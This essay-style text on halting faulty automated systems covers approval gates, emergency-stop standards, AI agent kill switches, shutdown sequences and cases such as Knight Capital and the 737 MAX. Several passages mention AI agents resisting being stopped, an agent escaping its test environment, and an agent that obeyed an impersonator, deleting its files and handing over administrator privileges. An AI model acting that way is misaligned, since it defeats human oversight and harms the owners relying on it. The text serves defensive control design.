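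A simple comparison shows when a gate is worth its cost. Let *f* be the share of actions that are wrong, *g* the share of those that a reviewer would catch, and *c* the cost of reviewing one action, including the delay. Let *H* be the harm from a wrong action that would remain after the best available interrupt or undo. A gate is worthwhile if

*f* × *g* × *H* > *c*

Suppose that one in 100 of an email agent's proposed deletions is a mistake, that its owner would catch eight in ten of these mistakes, and that each review costs 5p of the owner's time. Requiring approval is then worthwhile if *H*, the harm from a wrong deletion, is more than £6.25. Retrieving a message from the trash costs much less than that, so the owner could let the agent move messages there without approval. Permanently deleting a contract might cost hundreds of pounds, so the agent should need approval for permanent deletions.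 Limiting approval to such actions also reduces the number of requests, which gives the owner a better chance of reading each one.

Often an action can be only partly undone. The benefits office can send a missing payment on Friday, but it may not be able to reverse an eviction that followed from unpaid rent, so *H* has to include the consequences of an action as well as the action itself.

### Controls that work in one direction

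Requiring approval for a system's actions does not prevent harm caused by its failure to act. Spanish police have this problem with VioGén, which estimates the risk that a man who has abused his current or former partner will attack her again. The risk level determines how much protection the police must give her. If it is too low, she may not get the protection she needs, and nobody can undo a killing. Officers can therefore raise the level the software assigns, but not lower it.

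The current rules are in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), which took effect on 30 June 2025. An officer fills in a form about the risk factors, and the software assigns a level of low, medium, high or extreme. The officer may then change the result "al alza" (upward) if signs that the form does not capture make this necessary to protect the woman better. The same applies to later reassessments. A general definition in the protocol mentions the power to modify the result without specifying a direction, but the two rules that implement it cover only increases. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, officers using the previous version could also change the level "but only to increase it".

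A level can still fall when officers reassess the case and the software produces a new result. After the first follow-up assessment, they must reassess it within 72 hours for extreme risk, seven days for high and 30 days for medium. For low risk they have 60 days if court measures are in force and 90 if not. Officers have at most 72 hours to send the final police report to the court, and until they send it they can fill in the initial form again to correct a wrongly ticked box, even if that lowers the level.

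*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) presents the power to raise the score as a safeguard against ambiguous questions, which could produce a low score and leave a woman without protection. The rule against lowering the score also stops a busy police station from doing so to save work. But an overestimate takes officers away from other women, and it may affect the man too, because judges can use the results when they consider restraining orders. The rule is easiest to defend for extreme risk, where a reassessment follows within days, whereas an overestimate at medium risk may last a month.

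How often officers use this power is uncertain. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation, quotes officials who say officers accept the software's score about 95% of the time. Eticas' outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same figure. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) traces it to a 2014 study, so it may be out of date. It is also hard to interpret, because officers who think a level is too high leave it unchanged, as do those who agree with it.

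The investigation also found that in a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had been scored as negligible or low risk. (The 2025 protocol abolished the negligible level.) A low score therefore does not guarantee safety. But we cannot work out from this figure how many scores officers should have raised, because some low-scoring women will be killed even if the software ranks risks well, particularly if most women score low.

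Raising one woman's risk level does not help other women whose risk the same formula underestimates. *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026) reports that Madrid's regional government asked for an urgent review of VioGén in October 2026 because only 1% of active cases had a high or extreme level. If the formula is at fault, the ministry has to change it, because VioGén does not learn from its results or adjust its own cut-off points. *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that the ministry has analysed dozens of murders and attempted murders and is preparing a protocol with new risk factors, which the next government will have to introduce. Until then, officers can correct an underestimate only when they recognise it.

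Whether it is safer to let staff raise a score or lower it depends on what the score triggers. A high VioGén level brings protection, but a high fraud score in the benefits office stops somebody's payments. A one-way control should therefore let the benefits clerk lower a score or restore a payment alone, but require a second person's agreement for any suspension that the software did not propose.

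### A procedure for choosing

The person in charge of a faulty system can work through four questions.

1. What will the system do next, and could anyone reverse it? If nobody could, block that action at once, before looking for the cause.
2. Is halting safe? If it is, and nobody yet knows how far the fault reaches, halt the system. If halting would itself do harm, take over by hand or switch to a safer setting.
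3. Is the fault in one case, or in the rule or data behind many cases? Override a single case, but correct a rule or a data feed at its source.
4. What has the fault already done? A corrected rule seldom changes past decisions, so somebody has to find those and undo them.

The third question is often the hardest, because people usually first notice a faulty rule through a single case. The quickest test is to look for other cases with the same feature.

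In the benefits office, the clerk finds the wrong score for the woman in hospital on Monday, in time to restore her payment. Halting the scoring would be safe for claimants, but it would let fraudulent claims through over one mistake. The clerk should override the suspension in a way that the next night's scoring can't reverse. The override could last until she leaves hospital, with a review date visible to everyone on the screen. The clerk should then search for other claimants with a hospital address. If the software has suspended a dozen of their payments too, the rule about second addresses is wrong and a manager has to change it.

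A wrong threshold calls for a redirect. Suppose someone types 60 instead of 80 on Monday evening, and by Tuesday morning the software has suspended another 900 claims, all with scores between 61 and 80. Restoring them one by one, at two minutes each, would take 30 hours. A single clerk has about 15 working hours before Thursday, and the software would suspend the same claims again every night. The manager should set the threshold back to 80 and then restore the 900 payments as a group, because correcting the threshold may not release claims already suspended. Returning to 80 needs little testing because it is the old value. Before moving to a new value such as 90, the manager should run it on past claims and count how many known frauds it would miss.

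Now suppose the address file arrives on Tuesday night with its rows misaligned, so that each claimant has somebody else's address. On Wednesday morning the clerk finds 2,000 new suspensions. Some honest claimants score above 80, and some fraudulent ones no longer show the suspicious address that would have exposed them. No threshold can separate the two groups, and the clerk can't judge individual cases because the screen shows the same wrong addresses.

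Here the office should stop the scoring and restore every payment suspended since the bad file arrived. Suspensions from earlier nights can stay if the office has recorded when each one began. The office will probably pay some fraudulent claims on Thursday and have to try to recover the money later. Before switching the scoring on again, staff should load a correct file and compare the new scores with Monday's.

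If the same program also calculated everybody's payments, halting it on Wednesday would leave every claimant without money on Thursday. The office should instead pay last week's amounts and settle the differences once the data are right.

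## Building a stop that brings the system to a safe state

Industrial machinery had emergency stops long before anyone had to halt an AI agent, so its standards are a good place to start. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), usually called ISO 13850, sets out the international rules for emergency stops. A person must be able to trigger the stop with a single action, such as hitting a red button. The stop must always be available and take priority over all the machine's other functions, without disabling other protections such as fire suppression. The machine must stay stopped until somebody deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart it.

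A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller has no time to wonder whether a sudden halt will make things worse, so ISO requires designers to settle that question in advance. Pressing the stop button must end the dangerous movement without creating new dangers or requiring anyone to do anything else.

Sometimes part of the machine has to keep running for the stop to be safe. On a grinding machine, for example, a magnetic chuck holds the piece of steel that the wheel is grinding. If the stop switched off the magnet while the wheel was still turning, the steel could fly across the workshop.

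### Three ways to stop a motor

The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three stop categories, which Lenze's *Stop-categories (EN 60204)* explains for a motor.

- Category 0 cuts the power at once, and the motor coasts to a standstill or a mechanical brake stops it. This suits a light conveyor belt, which friction halts almost immediately.
- Category 1 slows the motor under control and cuts the power once it is standing still. This suits a heavy centrifuge, which might otherwise spin for minutes after losing power.
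- Category 2 slows the motor under control but keeps the power on afterwards, while the controller monitors the motor's position. This suits a robot arm that has to wait at an exact point while an operator switches it to another product.

Designers may use category 0 and category 1 stops in an emergency, but not category 2, according to wenglor's *Stop Category*. The motor still has power after a category 2 stop, so a controller fault could restart it.

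Cutting the power can be dangerous too. The sensor manufacturer Leuze gives the example of a machine part that has no brake and is moved up and down by compressed air. If somebody shuts off the air, the part can drop on whoever is underneath. Keeping the air on would hold the part up, but the machine could still move. The designer therefore has to add something that holds the part without air or power, such as a brake that a spring clamps shut when the pressure drops.

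### From the escalator to the AI agent

Perez compares four kinds of stop, each of which can do harm in a different way. Stopping an escalator is the simplest, because it affects only the people riding. Washington's transit authority used a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which brought the steps gently to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). The emergency button stopped them immediately, even though riders might fall.

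In a process plant, such as a refinery, the running equipment often keeps the process under control. Suppose a reactor holds chemicals that heat up as they react, and a pump circulates cooling water around it. An operator who cuts the power to everything also stops the pump, and the reactor may then overheat and burst. The operator should first shut off the supply of chemicals, and stop the pump only after the reaction has died down.

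On a railway, stopping one train can endanger others. Perez quotes an 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway, which required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, or to the nearest signal box. On the way he was to lay small explosive charges on the rails to warn the next driver.

Stopping between stations can also trap passengers near the danger. On current trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes only if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where people can get out. This is sensible, but passengers need to know that somebody has received the alarm. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out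 onto the track.

A train can be stopped without being in a safe state. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. The air brakes slowly lost pressure, and shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the town centre, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

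Regulators responded with rules about what has to hold a stopped train in place. The designer of any system that can be halted has to take the same precaution, by asking what the safe state depends on and how long that will last.

Stopping an AI agent can involve all these difficulties at once. The order of the shutdown steps may matter, other people may be relying on the agent's work, and processes it has already started may continue after it stops. Some agents may also act to avoid being stopped, which the escalator and the train cannot do.

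### Making the safe state the default

Process plants have an automatic layer of protection called a safety instrumented system, which consists of sensors, a logic unit and valves. In a chemical reactor, for example, a sensor measures the pressure. The logic unit compares the reading with a limit and, if the pressure is too high, closes a valve to shut off the supply of chemicals.

The designer also has to decide what happens if a wire breaks. If the logic unit had to send a signal to close the valve, a broken wire would leave the valve open. Most plants therefore use a continuous signal to hold the valve open against a spring, which closes it as soon as the signal disappears. A broken wire, a power cut and a deliberate shutdown then all close the valve. This is a fail-safe default, meaning that the loss of a signal leads to the safe state.

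The Metropolitan Railway's rule book contained such a default for people. A driver who ran over one of the explosive charges had to stop and look for a further signal. If he found none, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

A fail-safe default protects against a missing signal but not against a misread one. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms correctly indicated high pressure. The operators attributed this to a familiar problem with condensed water, and a release of toxic methyl mercaptan killed four workers.

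Engineers have proposed the same kind of default for AI. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests building a "keep-alive" signal into each chip in a data centre. A chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute, so they could halt the chips by no longer sending messages.

The disadvantage is that lost messages can make the chip halt unnecessarily. Suppose the chip halts after *k* missing messages in a row. If each message is lost independently with probability *p*, the chance that *k* particular messages are all lost is *p*^*k*.

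If a chip expects one message a minute and *p*, the chance that a message is lost, is one in 10,000, a chip that halts after one missing message will do so wrongly about once a week. A chip that halts only after two missing messages in a row will do so wrongly about once in 190 years, but a data centre with 10,000 such chips would still have a false halt about once a week. Waiting for the second missing message also means that a deliberate halt takes between one and two minutes instead of at most one. Real losses tend to come together, because a damaged cable loses every message until somebody repairs it, so the true rate of false halts would be higher.

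Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a related 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, for chips that would need a valid operating licence to run. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank considers them too weak to withstand sophisticated attempts to get round them. Someone would also have to check that new chips contained the mechanism, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists this check among the requirements for a halt. As Perez notes, the value of such a licence depends on who decides whether to renew it and what evidence they use.

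An organisation can adopt a fail-safe default without special hardware. According to Axios, OpenAI now has an AI monitor that alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, so they pause it even if they are still unsure. Thirty minutes is still a long time for an agent that can send hundreds of messages a minute.

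Switching off is the wrong default for some systems. When a program that regulates a patient's breathing stops, it has to hand over to a simpler device or a nurse, because otherwise the patient would get no air.

### Halting an AI agent

An AI model cannot send an email by itself. It produces text that requests an email, and a separate program, which holds the password to the mail account, sends it. Perez concludes that because this program is ordinary software, people can halt the agent by ordinary means, whatever text the model produces.

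People can revoke an agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it use accounts and services. They can also close its connections to those services or end the process, meaning the running copy of the program.

Each of these measures leaves a different gap. Some services check a credential only when a session begins, or accept it until it expires, so revoking it may not take effect for minutes or hours. Closing the connection blocks access during that delay, but the program may reconnect by another route. Ending the process stops the program at once, but a supervising program may restart it automatically, as happens on many servers after a crash. Doing all three is therefore safest. Designers can also give the agent credentials that expire after, say, five minutes and must be renewed from outside, so that any copy the office loses track of loses its access within five minutes.

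The three stop categories apply fairly well to agents. Revoking all of an agent's access immediately corresponds to category 0. In a category 1 stop, the agent would finish its current item and then lose access, so that no change is left half-finished. A timer outside the agent has to enforce the cutoff, because a faulty agent may never finish. A pause button that leaves the agent running with all its credentials corresponds to category 2. That is fine while someone answers the agent's question about the next task, but people should not rely on it in an emergency.

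None of these measures undoes what the agent has already done. A mail server that has accepted a message will send it even if the agent no longer exists. The agent may have started helper programs on other machines, or scheduled itself to run again in the evening. The halt may also fall between two changes that belong together, such as taking money from one account and adding it to another. Database software can prevent this last problem by grouping changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none does. But a transaction can't include an email to somebody outside the office.

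### A shutdown sequence for one task

Suppose 600 people have told the benefits office about a change in their rent, and the office assigns an agent to update their claims. For each claim, the agent writes a new weekly benefit into the database, replaces the payment instruction for Thursday's run, and emails the claimant the new amount. It starts at 10:00 on Tuesday with a helper program on a second server, and together they complete four claims a minute.

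At 11:00 the clerk notices that the agent has been reading monthly rents as weekly ones, so the new payments are far too high. By then it has completed 240 claims. Two more are half-finished, with a new amount in the database but the old payment instruction still in place. Of the 240 emails, 225 have gone out and 15 are waiting on the mail server. The agent has also scheduled itself to start again at 18:00 in case it doesn't finish.

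The clerk presses a stop button. It should set off the first four steps automatically, in this order:

1. Revoke the credentials of the agent and its helper, and close their connections to the database, the payment system and the mail server. This comes first because it prevents any further changes, even by a copy that nobody has found.
2. Hold the 15 waiting emails and the 240 new payment instructions. The mail server and payment system have already accepted them and no longer need the agent.
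3. Copy the agent's records to a place it can't write to, then end both processes and delete the 18:00 restart. Staff will need the records to find out what went wrong.
4. Check in the database's own log that no further changes are arriving, and show the clerk the result. The agent's own report would be weaker evidence, because the agent may be what is faulty.

The office has now prevented further errors, but the safe state lasts only until Thursday. The 240 claimants have no valid payment instruction, and if everybody goes home satisfied, none of them will get any money. This is a milder version of the train above Lac-Mégantic. The stop screen should therefore show the deadline next to the confirmation. The rest of the work needs people's judgement:

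5. Restore the old amounts for all 242 changed claims, and the old payment instructions for the 240 completed ones, from a backup.
6. Delete the 15 held emails, and write to the 225 people who received a wrong one. Some of them may already have made plans for the money.
7. Correct the fault, try the agent on a few claims, and have a person check the results. Only then should somebody issue new credentials and start it again. Lifting the hold must not restart it, just as resetting an emergency stop must not restart a machine.

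The order of steps 1 to 3 matters. If finding and ending the processes came first, the clerk might overlook the helper, which would go on changing claims. If the office held the payment queue before revoking the credentials, the agent could add new instructions through another route in the meantime. But mail leaves the server every few seconds, so step 2 should follow step 1 almost immediately, which is a good reason to automate both.

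An approval gate on the emails would have made step 6 much easier. If the gate had held the emails until a person released them all together at the end of the day, the office would only have had to delete the unsent ones.

### Choosing where to cut

The benefits office controls its own database and servers, but in a larger incident, different organisations may control the places where somebody could intervene. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes "intervention levels" that range from chips and buildings to software and communications. Each level has one or more intervention owners, who have the technical control to carry out a shutdown. An owner may be neither the company that developed the AI nor the one that uses it.

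Actions at every level can also be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one internet address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broad actions do more damage to bystanders. For example, thousands of other customers may be using the same building.

The table applies this scheme to a running agent. The owners and likely gaps come mainly from Perez and from *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether American authorities could stop an AI system by cutting its electricity.

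| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Who controls it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and tools | Revoke one credential | Revoke every credential in a company's account | The organisation using the agent | The agent may use another tool, or a credential nobody knows about |
| The agent's program | End one process | Shut down its server | That organisation or its cloud provider | A copy elsewhere |
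| Access to the model | Block one customer | Withdraw the model from everyone | The model's developer | Actions already requested, and copies on other people's machines |
| Network | Block one address | Disconnect a whole site | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centres | Traffic over any route they missed |
| Chips and buildings | Disconnect one chip | Shut down a data centre | The data centre's operator | Copies in other buildings |
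| Electricity grid | None that spares the site's other users | Cut off the site | The utility or grid operator | The whole site, on backup power |

Colgan and colleagues call cutting the power the least precise and costliest way to stop an AI system and, at best, a weak backstop, although people often imagine it is the surest. Cutting grid power may not stop the system, since data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events kept running on backup power. Perez notes that a sudden loss of power can also corrupt the records investigators need. Cutting the power would make most sense when a moderately dangerous system runs on known hardware, its developer can't shut down the software, and the data centre won't cooperate.

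The right level depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast a criminal who misuses a commercial model with an agent that has escaped from its test environment without its operator's knowledge. A company can stop the criminal by blocking an address or an account. Stopping the escaped agent may require organisations that have never worked together to take several broader actions at once. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that whoever orders a shutdown should establish where the incident comes from, the least disruptive way to halt it, who controls that method and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked.

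For most organisations, the first level is the most useful, because they control it themselves and can make it precise. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. Axios reports that an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and that it blocks the credentials the agent needs. Several ranges help only if people can tell them apart under pressure. For the same reason, in factories where different buttons stop different machines, ISO requires the area each button covers to be clear at the button itself.

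The difficulty also grows quickly with scale. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, tells Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", since somebody can unplug a cable, but that a worldwide one would be "almost impossible". He thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far. This seems right for an office like the one in the example, and it means that knowing where every copy of an agent runs is more valuable than any particular switch.

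### Keeping the stop separate from the agent

A stop must not depend on the component it is supposed to stop. Summer Yue's orders to the agent OpenClaw failed partly because she sent them through the agent's own chat. A fault in an agent can easily disable a stop that passes through that agent, even if the agent has no reason to resist.

A stop can fail far more often when it depends on the system it is meant to stop. Suppose an agent goes badly wrong in one task out of 100, and a separate stop fails one time in 50. If the two failures are independent, both happen in one task out of 5,000. Now suppose the stop is a message that the agent has to read and obey, and that an agent that has gone wrong ignores such messages half the time. Both failures then happen in one task out of 200, which is 25 times as often. Tests on an agent that is working properly may not reveal this problem, because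 the stop may work every time.

TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* recommends a separate control plane, meaning a set of controls outside both the model's reasoning and the software that runs the agent. In the benefits office, the stop button would send its command to the systems that issue and check credentials. The agent would have no access to those systems.

Designers can easily overlook a part that the stop and the agent share. The stop page might run on the same server as the agent and fail to load because the agent has used up the server's memory. Both might depend on the same login service. Or the agent might have administrator rights and be able to create a new account after losing its old one. To find such connections, an engineer can list everything between the button and the payment system, then check whether the agent could change each item and whether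 one fault could disable both that item and the agent.

A separate safety system also needs protection from outsiders. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. According to Perez, its makers had built it to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to shut the plant down safely. Investigators discovered it only because it accidentally triggered a shutdown. Otherwise, the operators might have gone on believing that they had a working stop.

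### Checking who gives the order

Anyone is allowed to stop an escalator, but a stop command sent over a network could come from anyone in the world. Perez describes an agent that obeyed a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. It shut itself down, deleted its files and gave him its administrator privileges.

An opinion piece in CyberScoop opposes the AI Kill Switch Act, an American bill that would require developers of advanced AI to maintain a way to shut it down, because a compulsory control could itself become a weakness in the country's digital infrastructure. This objection is much stronger against a single remote control over many systems than against a button that halts one agent in one office. Anyone who stole the key to the remote control could halt all the systems at once. If the systems needed a keep-alive signal to keep running, an attacker could halt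 them just by jamming it.

Checking identity takes time, mostly because people are slow to prove who they are. A computer can verify a digital signature in well under a second, but a frightened clerk may need two minutes to find a password. At four claims a minute, the benefits agent would get eight more claims wrong in that time. The office can avoid most of the delay by checking identity before an emergency. If the clerk signs in at the start of the shift, the stop button works without another check. A physical switch in a staff-only room needs no password because the door lock already keeps other people out.

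Limiting what the stop command can do also helps. The stranger with the false name did lasting damage because the agent accepted orders to delete files and hand over its privileges along with the order to stop. If a stop command can only revoke access and hold queues, a false one causes the benefits office some delay, which the staff can make up before Thursday. The office can then let every clerk halt the agent.

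Stopping the whole payment system would do much more harm, so the office might require two people to confirm it, as long as both are always reachable. Restarting should require the strictest check. Nobody is in danger while the agent is idle, at least until the next payment is due, so there is time to confirm who is asking for the restart and whether anyone has fixed the fault.

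## Making sure that people can act in time

Finding a password is one of several delays between the first sign of a fault and the moment a system halts. People can prevent the harm only if all these delays together fit within the time budget:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to transmit + time to halt < time to harm

Both periods start at the first sign of the fault. Transmitting covers everything between the decision and the arrival of the command, such as a login or a phone call. Halting covers whatever the system still does after the command arrives, so for a car it includes braking time.

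One fault can have several deadlines for intervening. If on Tuesday the benefits office's agent misreads monthly rents as weekly ones, the office has two days before the wrong payments go out, but only about four minutes before the first wrong email leaves the mail server. Where harm builds up gradually, somebody has to decide how much would be intolerable and measure how long it takes to reach that point.

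Listing the times separately shows which one is worth shortening. The agent ran for an hour and completed 240 claims before the clerk noticed a problem. At that rate, a stop button that worked ten seconds faster would have spared one claimant at most. If the agent had paused after its first ten claims for someone to check them, the office would probably have had only those ten to correct.

### What lengthens each step

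People take longer to notice a fault when the warnings go to an inbox that nobody reads, or when hundreds of harmless alerts surround the important one. They also take longer when their only job is to watch. Drivers need what psychologists call situation awareness, which means knowing how fast the car is going, what the traffic is doing and what is likely to happen next. A person supervising a self-driving car doesn't need this knowledge from moment to moment, so it fades. If the automation then fails, they have to rebuild it while the car is drifting out of its lane. A more reliable system may make this worse, because the supervisor gets less practice at taking over.

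People take longer to understand a problem when one broken part sets off several alarms, or when a display mixes the effects of different programs. They take longer to decide whether to halt a system when a halt is expensive and nobody has settled beforehand how bad a problem must be to justify it. OpenAI's 30-minute limit on investigating an alarm before pausing the agent shortens both steps.

After that, the person may have to wait on a phone line or log in. How long the system then takes to stop depends mostly on physics and on work already in progress. A loaded lorry, for example, needs longer to stop than an empty one.

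Designers should plan for the time a slow operator needs on a bad day. Suppose operators have one minute to halt a machine before a fault causes harm. If nine operators in ten need 20 seconds and the tenth needs two minutes, the average is only 30 seconds, but one fault in ten will still cause harm.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the loss to a mistake in installing software.

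Knight handled about a tenth of trading in shares listed in the United States. A program called SMARS took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. In the days before 1 August, a technician installed new code on the servers that ran SMARS but missed one of the eight. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders meant for the new function started the old one on that server. Knight had also moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once a customer's order was complete, and had never retested Power Peg afterwards. As a result, the server kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled.

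SMARS made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

The first sign of the fault came at 8:01 that morning, when an internal system began sending staff emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The company could have fixed the fault at no cost during those 89 minutes, but it didn't notice the problem.

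Once trading began, senior staff did see huge positions building up in one account. They were watching PMON, a display-only monitoring screen that raised no alarms and didn't show the account's limit, so they had to know the limit already. PMON's figures also became inaccurate when trading was heavy. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the huge ones came from.

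Knight's staff looked for the cause while SMARS went on trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned, and its technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. To disconnect SMARS, they needed to know only that the company was making enormous trades that nobody had ordered, not what was causing them.

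A loss of $460 million in 45 minutes is about $10 million a minute. If the loss grew at a constant rate, a halt after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million and saved the other $409 million. The loss in the first five minutes was probably smaller than that, because the attempted repair sped the fault up partway through, and a large unwanted holding usually costs more per share to sell than a small one.

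Even five minutes would have been too slow to keep the account within its $2 million limit, which Knight had not connected to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion, or nearly $2.5 million for each second of the 45 minutes. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit within a second of the market opening. An automatic block could have reacted that fast, though no person could, and Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in another part of the firm.

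### Rules for halting automated trading

The American rule that Knight broke, Rule 15c3-5, deals with orders before they reach the market. Since 2011 it has required brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. A broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. In Knight's review, compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges, in the first case it had brought under the rule.

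European law also requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to withdraw orders already in the market. Under Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm must be able, in an emergency, to withdraw some or all of its open orders at once from every trading venue it uses. The version in Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality* (2018), which has applied since January 2018, also requires the firm to be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for an order. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), the EU markets regulator's reply to a question about whether firms had to link all their systems to a single button, defines the duty by its result: the firm must be able to withdraw any or all outstanding orders at once.

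The duty to identify the source would have helped Knight's staff, who spent much of their time trying to find it. Cancelling orders would have helped less, because it can't reverse completed trades and SMARS would have immediately sent new orders. A useful kill function therefore has to block new orders as well. Because a person has to trigger it, a firm that can lose millions in a minute also needs automatic limits for the first seconds. Staff can then use the kill function to stop faults that stay within those limits, such as a long run of small, bad trades.

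### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could disable MCAS, the flight-control software involved in two crashes of the aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. It used one sensor at a time to detect whether the nose was too high, and each push could last about ten seconds. The pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they let go. To prevent it from restarting, they had to flip two cutout switches between their seats, which cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. They then had to adjust the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

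The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), examined how quickly Boeing had expected pilots to intervene. Following federal guidance, Boeing assumed they would respond in about four seconds. In one of Boeing's own simulator sessions, a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic.

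American accident investigators found another weakness in the assumption. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement, but not the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, the captain's control column shook continuously to warn of a stall, and the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. The crew's manual did not mention MCAS. The captain countered it more than 20 times with the trim switches and then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to offset it.

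The day before, a different crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft. They had an extra pilot in the cockpit, used the cutout switches and landed safely. So the switches worked, and a crew without special knowledge could think to use them. But their success is poor evidence that two pilots could do the same in four seconds.

Boeing had told pilots about the cutout switches before the Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019. The crew used them to cut the electric power about 35 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabiliser. They then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand, but the aircraft was flying so fast, with its engines still near take-off power, that they could not turn it. They switched the electric power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died in the crash.

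In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods draw a wider lesson from the two crashes. They call automation wrong when its action would suit a situation that does not exist. MCAS lowered the nose because a sensor reading wrongly indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. Automation is strong when it has enough authority to do serious harm, which shortens the time before harm occurs. It is silent when it gives people little sign of what it is doing, so they take longer to notice and understand the problem.

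The wheel beside the pilots' knees turned whenever MCAS moved the stabiliser, but it also turns often in normal flight, and a shaking control column is much harder to ignore. After the grounding, Boeing gave pilots more time to respond by changing the software so that it compares two sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column.

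### Helping and redirecting driverless cars

Anyone who wants to change what a driverless car does has to reach it from outside. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has remote staff for this purpose. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they answer questions that a car's software sends in uncertain situations, but they don't drive the cars or watch any of them continuously. The software can use or reject their answers. Only a specialised team based in the United States could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

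*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that Tesla's remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, so outsiders can't tell how much the cars depend on those staff.

Waymo's arrangement has a serious limitation because it relies on the car to request help. If the software wrongly treats a closed lane as open, the car may not send a request, and the remote staff will have no reason to step in. The staff can also give wrong answers. The companies assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

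The senator's report also criticises the connection delay, which at Waymo is typically 150 milliseconds one way for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad. A car travelling at 65 miles an hour covers about seven metres in 250 milliseconds, so the delay would matter a great deal to someone steering it remotely. It matters much less when a stationary car is waiting for advice, because the person advising it needs several seconds just to look at the scene.

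Police and firefighters often have to redirect a driverless car on the street, which takes somebody away from the emergency at every step. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), filed with the state regulator partly on behalf of the city's fire and police departments, describes the steps. Firefighters first try hand signals. If these fail, they try to speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it away.

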